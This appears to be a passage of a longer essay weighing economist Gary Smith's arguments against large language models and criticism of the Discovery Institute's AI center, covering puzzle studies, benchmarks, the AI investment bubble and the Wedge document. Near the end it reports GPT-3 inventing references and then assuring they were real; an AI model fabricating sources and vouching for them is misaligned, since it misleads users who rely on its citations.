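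A single prompt can refute a sweeping claim or reveal a kind of mistake that nobody had thought to look for. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had compared GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert on any topic, and a mislabeled possum is fair evidence against that. But one prompt can't show how often a model fails, why it failed or whether the next model will fail too. Even repeating a prompt a few times leaves the failure rate very uncertain. GPT-5 misunderstood a Will Rogers joke five times out of six, according to Mind Matters' *Scaling Up is Not Going to Make Large Language Models Intelligent* (2025). The 95% confidence interval for its failure rate on that joke runs from about 36% to more than 99%.

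Smith's examples also have a selection problem, which he of all people should recognize. He told Marks that he plays a "parlor game" of finding questions that make AI give stupid answers. A collection of failures found this way leaves out the questions AI answered well, like the barn with only the successful target left on it. Smith says his examples are not "gotchas" but demonstrations that LLMs are inherently unreliable. They do show that a fluent model can fail at something easy without warning, which is a good reason to check its work. But no list of past mistakes can establish that LLMs are inherently unreliable, because that claim covers future models too.

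### Reasoning and flashes of genius

By 2025 companies were selling "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In his June 2025 article on them, Smith relied on a study in which Apple researchers tested such models on puzzles of increasing difficulty. The reasoning models did worse than ordinary models on the easiest versions and better on the intermediate ones. Both kinds failed completely on the hardest, even when the researchers supplied a procedure for solving the puzzle.

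Part of this tested whether the models could write out a long series of moves without a mistake. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three rods, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so the 15 disks in the hardest version need 32,767. A person who understood the puzzle perfectly would probably make a mistake writing them all out, and would do better to write a short program. One model declared a puzzle impossible when it could only write text, but solved it and harder versions once it had tools. However, the models managed up to 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but no more than five in the river-crossing puzzle, so the length of the solution can't fully explain their failures.

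Smith was not surprised by any of this. He wrote that it would be "truly surprising" if a model solved puzzles that had not been solved on the internet or anticipated by its trainers. Reasoning models soon did this at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year, and won gold medals. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasted those medals with the Apple study and asked what would count as a sign of "real" reasoning if the medals don't.

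On the podcast, Marks had gone further, saying that computers are incapable of "flashes of genius", meaning something creative that goes beyond what they were trained with. His examples were the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, who woke up with the solution to a problem, and Nikola Tesla, who thought of a motor while walking on a beach. "I don't think that'll ever happen," Marks said of machines. Smith replied, "No, I don't, either."

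On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), calls the two big open problems in optimization. The first concerns linear programming, which means finding the best value of a quantity such as profit under limits such as a supply of materials:

$$\text{maximize } c^{\mathsf T}x \quad \text{subject to } Ax \le b.$$

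The AI found an algorithm that mathematicians had long wanted. It solves linear programs efficiently, in a number of arithmetic steps that does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. The AI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the flat-sided shape, usually in many dimensions, that a linear program's constraints enclose. The conjecture held that a short path along the edges joins any two corners of the shape. Lean, a proof-checking program, verified the disproof.

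Nobody had these answers, so no model could have copied them from the internet and no trainer could have supplied them. They seem to qualify under Marks's own definition. Marks could reply that the AI combined known techniques, but mathematicians do that too. He could also say that a real flash of genius has to be a conscious experience, but that would no longer be a claim about what a machine can discover.

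Smith's part in the exchange is easier to defend, because he moved on at once to "more prosaic things" that a proof can't settle, such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime or do a job well. His strongest example is a lawyer whose client has been offered a plea deal just before a murder trial. The lawyer has to judge this particular jury and prosecutor, and can't look up the odds in a table of past cases. Smith says that a model can't form such judgments, but he has not compared the track records of lawyers and models, which he would need to do to show this.

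### Limited economic value

The show notes for the first podcast, Mind Matters' *The AI Bubble*, summarize Smith's economic view as "limited practical economic value", and the June 2026 reissue repeats the phrase. Smith conceded to Marks that chatbots were "absolutely magical" to talk to, but said people were still trying to work out how to make money from them. In Mind Matters' *LLMs Are Bad at Good Things, Good at Bad Things* (2025), he argued that chatbots would not raise productivity enough to justify their cost.

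The first results of a direct test favored Smith. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. In October 2025, the best agent's work was at least as good as the professional's on only 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models.

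Fable still falls short on most of the projects, so the index doesn't show that it can replace a freelancer. But it doesn't have to succeed every time to be worth using. Suppose that a professional charges $H$ for a project, that trying an AI first and checking its work costs $C$, and that the AI succeeds with probability $p$. If the client hires the professional only when the AI fails, trying the AI first saves money on average when

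$$C + (1-p)H < H, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad C < pH.$$

For a $1,000 project, the attempt and the check together had to cost less than $25 at the 2025 success rate. At the rate thirteen months later, in 2026, they can cost up to $413, so "limited" now looks like a poor description.

Smith could object by citing Goodhart's law, as he did in Mind Matters' *Are AI Developers As Smart As They Are Made Out To Be?* (2026). The law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Companies do compete on benchmarks, and some of the rise may come from training for this kind of project. But paid freelance work is at least closer to what customers want than exam questions are.

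Being able to check an answer also weakens Smith's favorite dilemma, that people who know the answer don't need a chatbot and people who don't know it can't trust one. Dembski, whose speech opened the center, called this "too simplistic" in Mind Matters' *Anti-AI Absolutism* (2026). He wrote that people can recognize a right answer that they couldn't recall, or follow the links that a chatbot gives. Smith had made the same exception on the podcast, with the example of someone who has forgotten what the B in LBJ stands for, but he limited it to cases where a mistake would matter little. A mistake would have mattered in the disproof of the Hirsch conjecture, and nobody knew the answer, but nobody had to trust the AI because Lean could check the proof. The dilemma holds only where checking is about as hard as doing the work, as it may be with the plea deal.

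### The bubble

Whether AI companies are worth what investors pay for them is a separate question, and one in Smith's own field. On the podcast he said bubbles are driven by the fear of missing out and by the "greater fool" theory, under which people pay a foolish price hoping to sell to a bigger fool. He had identified the dot-com bubble at a conference in March 2000, when Yahoo's share price was 2,375 times its earnings per share. Yahoo later lost 95% of its value. Smith thought the AI bubble was worse because profits were even harder to find. He cited an estimate that the industry would need $600 billion in annual revenue to justify its investments, and didn't believe it could reach that figure.

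That version of the argument depended on chatbots not being very useful, but by June 2026 Smith had a better one. In Mind Matters' *Speculation in Large Language Models* (2026), he wrote that LLMs "are here to stay and will surely change our lives", but compared them to railroads, bicycles, cars and airlines, great inventions that each attracted too many companies and too much money, and most of the investors lost money. He cited Warren Buffett's description of the worst sort of business, which grows quickly, needs a lot of capital to grow and earns little or nothing. On this argument, competition can keep profits low however good the models become.

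According to Smith, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, while the company expected to lose a total of $115 billion before turning a profit in 2029. He had told Marks that a price of 30 times earnings is already "bubbly". Even at that multiple, OpenAI would need to earn about $28 billion a year.

AI shares did fall sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology companies, dropped 5.5% on November 5 to close about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending, much as Smith had been. The falls don't measure what the models can do. The optimization results came out while shares were falling.

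They are also far from Yahoo's 95%. Smith gave no date for the crash, and following an early warning can be expensive. The Nasdaq was at about 19,500 when the first podcast came out in January 2025. On December 4, 2026, even after the sell-off, it was at 24,187, almost a quarter higher.

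## Criticism of the Discovery Institute connection

Most critics of the Walter Bradley Center object to the Discovery Institute and say little about Smith. Their objections mainly concern two parts of the institute's history: a strategy document that leaked in 1999 and a 2005 court ruling.

### The Wedge document and the Dover ruling

The Discovery Institute started its intelligent design program in 1996 and in 1998 drafted a plan for it, now known as the Wedge document. The National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution, recounts in *A Crystal Anniversary for the Wedge Document* that a mail clerk in Seattle was asked to copy the plan, which came in a packet marked "TOP SECRET". The plan soon reached the internet, and according to Religion News Service's *Discovery Institute's 'Wedge' Document Described 20-Year Strategy* (2005), it became the basis for a book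 by the philosopher Barbara Forrest.

The plan's two governing goals were to defeat scientific materialism, the view that everything is matter and energy or comes from them, and to replace it with the understanding that "nature and human beings are created by God". It compared materialist science to a giant tree and the institute's strategy to a wedge that could split the trunk. It aimed to make intelligent design the dominant perspective in science within twenty years.

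The plan doesn't mention AI, though it criticizes modern thinkers for portraying people as "animals or machines". The institute itself linked strong AI to its campaign against materialism about five years later, in a reply to its critics called *The "Wedge Document": "So What?"*. The reply, published more than a decade before the center opened, lists strong AI among the theories that support materialism and says that the institute had backed research challenging such theories. It also says that AI's advocates had "utterly failed" to reduce the mind to an algorithm.

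Some of the same people have worked on both. John West, who helped organize the center, was associate director of the intelligent design program when the institute wrote that reply. Dembski is a fellow of both programs, according to Intelligent Design the Future's *Can AI Accurately Portray Intelligent Design?*

The court case began after the school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, voted 6–3 in October 2004 to make students aware of "gaps/problems" in Darwin's theory and of intelligent design. Biology teachers refused to read out the required statement, so administrators read it to their classes. Parents sued, and in *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* (2005), Judge John Jones ruled that the policy violated the constitutional ban on establishing a religion. He wrote that the statement gave students "a religious alternative masquerading as a scientific theory". He concluded that intelligent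 design was not science and could not "uncouple itself from its creationist, and thus religious, antecedents" (Education Week, 2005).

The institute filed a brief in the case but was not a party to it. The ruling has legal force only in one federal district, and it concerns what public schools may teach, not whether machines can think. Critics of the center bring it up because the judge found that intelligent design, the institute's best-known idea, was religion presented as science, and they suspect the same of the institute's work on AI.

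### Reactions from 2018 to 2024

Around the center's launch in July 2018, a scientist who used machine learning in biology and medicine posted a friendlier response on Peaceful Science, a forum about science and religion. In the thread, *The Discovery Institute's Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, he called Walter Bradley a friend and described his reaction as "split". He was glad to see the institute move beyond the "anti-evolution drum" it had been beating for 25 years, and thought it might contribute to a debate about values in which technical expertise mattered less. But AI was also his own field, and he worried that the old quarrels would carry over into it, though he hoped for "a fresh start".

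Mind Matters continued to cover intelligent design. In December 2022, for example, its article *An Intelligent Design Debate With a Chatbot* presented an exchange in which Dembski questioned ChatGPT about the subject. The article called ChatGPT's first answer "coherent, but notably biased" and said Dembski had stumped the chatbot.

Jerry Coyne, an evolutionary biologist and longtime opponent of the institute, made a harsher criticism in 2023. On his blog, Why Evolution Is True, he wrote that the institute was using AI to confirm human exceptionalism, which he equated with the existence of God, and called this "a fundamentally religious purpose". His evidence was the center's mission statement and the goals of the Wedge document.

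Coyne has a good case about the institute's purpose, since the institute's own reply puts strong AI on the materialist side of the dispute. But human exceptionalism and the existence of God are separate claims. John Searle, who argued against strong AI with his Chinese Room thought experiment, held that brains produce minds through ordinary biology. A person can reject strong AI without any religious belief, so the center's motive doesn't make its conclusion religious.

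In April 2024 the website Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets, gave Mind Matters a "low credibility" rating and placed it in its "conspiracy-pseudoscience" category. Media Bias/Fact Check's entry, *Mind Matters*, cites articles on euthanasia, intelligent design, climate change and the origins of Covid-19, none of them by Smith. It lists "None to date" under failed fact checks. The rating is therefore a judgment about the site's positions, especially its rejection of scientific consensus, rather than a measured rate of error. The raters recommend checking outlets in this category article by article.

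### The institute's reply

The institute argues that its critics have confused the implications of a theory with the basis for it, and that a scientist may welcome a result for religious reasons and still have good evidence for it. "Motives don't matter in science," the institute wrote in its reply to the Wedge critics. "Evidence does." As an example, it noted that the biologist Richard Dawkins praised Darwin's theory for making it possible to be "an intellectually fulfilled atheist", which is no argument against evolution.

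This reply is logically correct, although it doesn't help an argument whose evidence is poor. Motives also affect which evidence people look for and which findings they publish, which the reply doesn't address. An organization that has announced its conclusion in advance is unlikely to publicize results that contradict it.

When AI and Faith asked Marks how the fellows deal with secular and religious "orthodoxies", he replied that each had their own perspective and that he could answer only for himself. He contrasted Mind Matters with sites full of "untutored journalists", saying that its contributors included brain surgeons, "world class economists" and computer scientists. The institute has invited opponents to its technology conference, COSM. Ray Kurzweil, who has predicted for decades that machines will match and surpass human intelligence, has spoken there.

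Smith's case supports Marks on independence, because Smith argues without theological premises. But the institute uses his arguments in a way he may not have intended. Intelligent Design the Future, the podcast that rebroadcast his interview in June 2026, now carries two Mind Matters episodes a month. According to the podcast's introduction to Smith's episode, Mind Matters won't often discuss intelligent design explicitly, but it explores the nature of intelligence, the origin of information and human uniqueness, "all concepts that are central to the theory of intelligent design". Listeners thus heard an economist's doubts about chatbots and AI companies as part of a larger case for design. Those doubts don't support that case, because overpriced companies and chatbots that make things up are equally likely whether or not anyone designed life.

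### Critics of Smith himself

Smith drew criticism in March 2022 on the blog of the statistician Andrew Gelman. Smith had reported on Mind Matters that GPT-3's answers improved suspiciously from one day to the next. Its answer to a question about whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat changed from "no definitive answer" to the match a day later. OpenAI had disclosed that it hired about 40 contractors to help train the model, and Smith concluded that they were cleaning up its answers by hand. Gelman repeated the claim in *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022).

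One reader pointed out that a creationist think tank hosted Smith's article, and Gelman agreed that there was "some really weird stuff at that site". Other readers examined Smith's claim. A former OpenAI employee who had helped write the GPT-3 paper disputed it, and Smith answered that everything he had written was "100% accurate". After a reporter obtained a denial from OpenAI, Smith wrote, "I was mistaken", and Gelman corrected his post.

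A reader also found a better explanation for the change in the model's answers. OpenAI offered two versions of the model, and Smith had probably used the older one on the first day and the newer one on the second. With randomness turned off, the two versions gave answers much like those he had recorded. Smith had described a real change but misidentified its cause. In the same discussion, he stated as fact that GPT-3 could correctly cube 111,222,333. Another reader tried it, and the answer was too small by a factor of about ten trillion. The remark about the think tank was accurate, but it did not help readers find either mistake.

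*Yet Another Crappy Analysis of AI* (2023), by the computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit, attacks an article that Smith published in Salon but does not mention the center. Shallit had more reason than most to mention it. From 2014 to 2021 he repeatedly asked Marks for the calculation behind a claim that a picture of Mount Rushmore contains more information than one of Mount Fuji, and he reported getting no reply. Mind Matters has also claimed in a headline that Shallit "doesn't know how computers work".

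Smith claimed that the model doesn't know what words mean, and Shallit objected that Smith hadn't given a testable definition of knowing this. In Smith's example, the chatbot gave a wrong answer when asked to start with 47 pennies, throw away 44 and divide the rest into equal groups. Shallit tried the question with three groups and got the right answer, one penny per group. His better point is that a mistake in arithmetic isn't evidence that the chatbot doesn't know what "penny" means, and that understanding comes in degrees.

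Readers of Gelman's blog raised a different problem in June 2023, when his post *AI as Wiley E Coyote and a funny thing about worstfish* (2023) discussed an article by Smith and Jeffrey Funk. Smith and Funk were answering Erwin Mayer, an investment manager who thought that language models already had more common sense than children. They quoted GPT-3 output stating that a spoon is faster than a turtle. One reader complained that GPT-4 had made such examples obsolete, and Gelman replied that the post had been waiting for several months. Another example remains more relevant as a warning. GPT-3 generated references for the health benefits of eating a pound of M&Ms a day, followed by assurances that they were real, but Smith and Funk could find none of them.

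No statement by Smith about intelligent design or his reasons for joining the center has turned up. His book *Distrust* (2023) defends science and warns about disinformation, the misuse of statistics and data mining, but this does not show whether he rejects or endorses the institute.

### Two cases against AI

The center argues that machines have permanent limits. West wrote in Mind Matters that AI "will never become conscious" and "will never truly be autonomous". Marks bases this claim on the limits of computation, and others in his circle go further. Michael Egnor, a neurosurgeon who has interviewed Marks for Mind Matters, argued in 2020 that only people can reason abstractly, because only they have rational souls made in the image of a Creator. He called this "a scientific inference", in a passage that Shallit quotes. No improvement in AI could count against such a claim unless its defenders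 first said what would qualify as abstract reasoning in a machine.

Smith, by contrast, has proposed a test that a machine could pass without consciousness or a soul. He described the "Smith Test" in the 2022 discussion on Gelman's blog. A computer analyzes a set of data by any method and reports which relationships it identifies as useful for prediction. It passes if a panel of people agrees that the relationships make sense. In another version, the computer has to sort a list of correlations into meaningful and coincidental ones.

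The test is flawed because it uses human judgment as the standard. A computer that discovered Smith's own finding about stocks with clever ticker symbols might fail, because a sensible panel could easily dismiss the finding. But the test at least turns the dispute about understanding into one about performance, as Shallit had asked.

Smith's argument overlaps with the center's when he moves from AI's present failures to permanent limits. He agreed with Marks that machines would never have a "flash of genius". When Marks suggested in the same interview that developers might fix chatbots' invented facts, Smith said he didn't think so, because the models don't understand words. Like the center's argument, his lacks a reason why a machine without understanding could not become reliable. Smith and the center also share a concern about misplaced trust in AI, which doesn't depend on either one's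 view of the mind. West warns that treating AI as autonomous could lead to manipulation and tyranny, while Smith worries about trusting it with decisions about loans, jobs and prison sentences.

### From the venue to the argument

How much should the venue count against an argument? Bayes' rule gives a way to think about it. For any claim that an outlet publishes,

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{published})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{published})} = \frac{P(\text{published} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{published} \mid \text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}.$$

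Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before review. If a careful journal accepts 30% of true claims and 10% of false ones, publication there raises the odds that the claim is true to three to one. If another outlet prints whatever suits its position, accepting true and false claims at the same rate, publication there leaves the odds even, so it is no evidence for or against the claim. It would count against the claim only if the outlet printed false claims more readily than true ones.

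A site that exists to defend human exceptionalism has little reason to balance Smith's collection of AI failures with successes, so people who rely on it alone could be misled even if every report is accurate. Smith told Marks that findings nobody can repeat are "undermining the credibility of science", and he wants better statistics. West has written that many people consider "the current scientific elite" untrustworthy, and he blames scientists' attitudes and practices. Readers who already distrust biologists may mistake Smith's complaint for support for rejecting evolution.

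Smith doesn't depend on the center for a platform. Oxford University Press published *The AI Delusion*, MarketWatch ran his article on the AI bubble, and Mind Matters pointed its readers to the piece he and Funk wrote for Salon. Where he publishes doesn't affect his car loan calculation, which anyone can repeat. The venue matters more for his chatbot anecdotes, because readers often can't rerun an old model and have to trust the author and editors, who missed the mismatch in o1's river-crossing answer.
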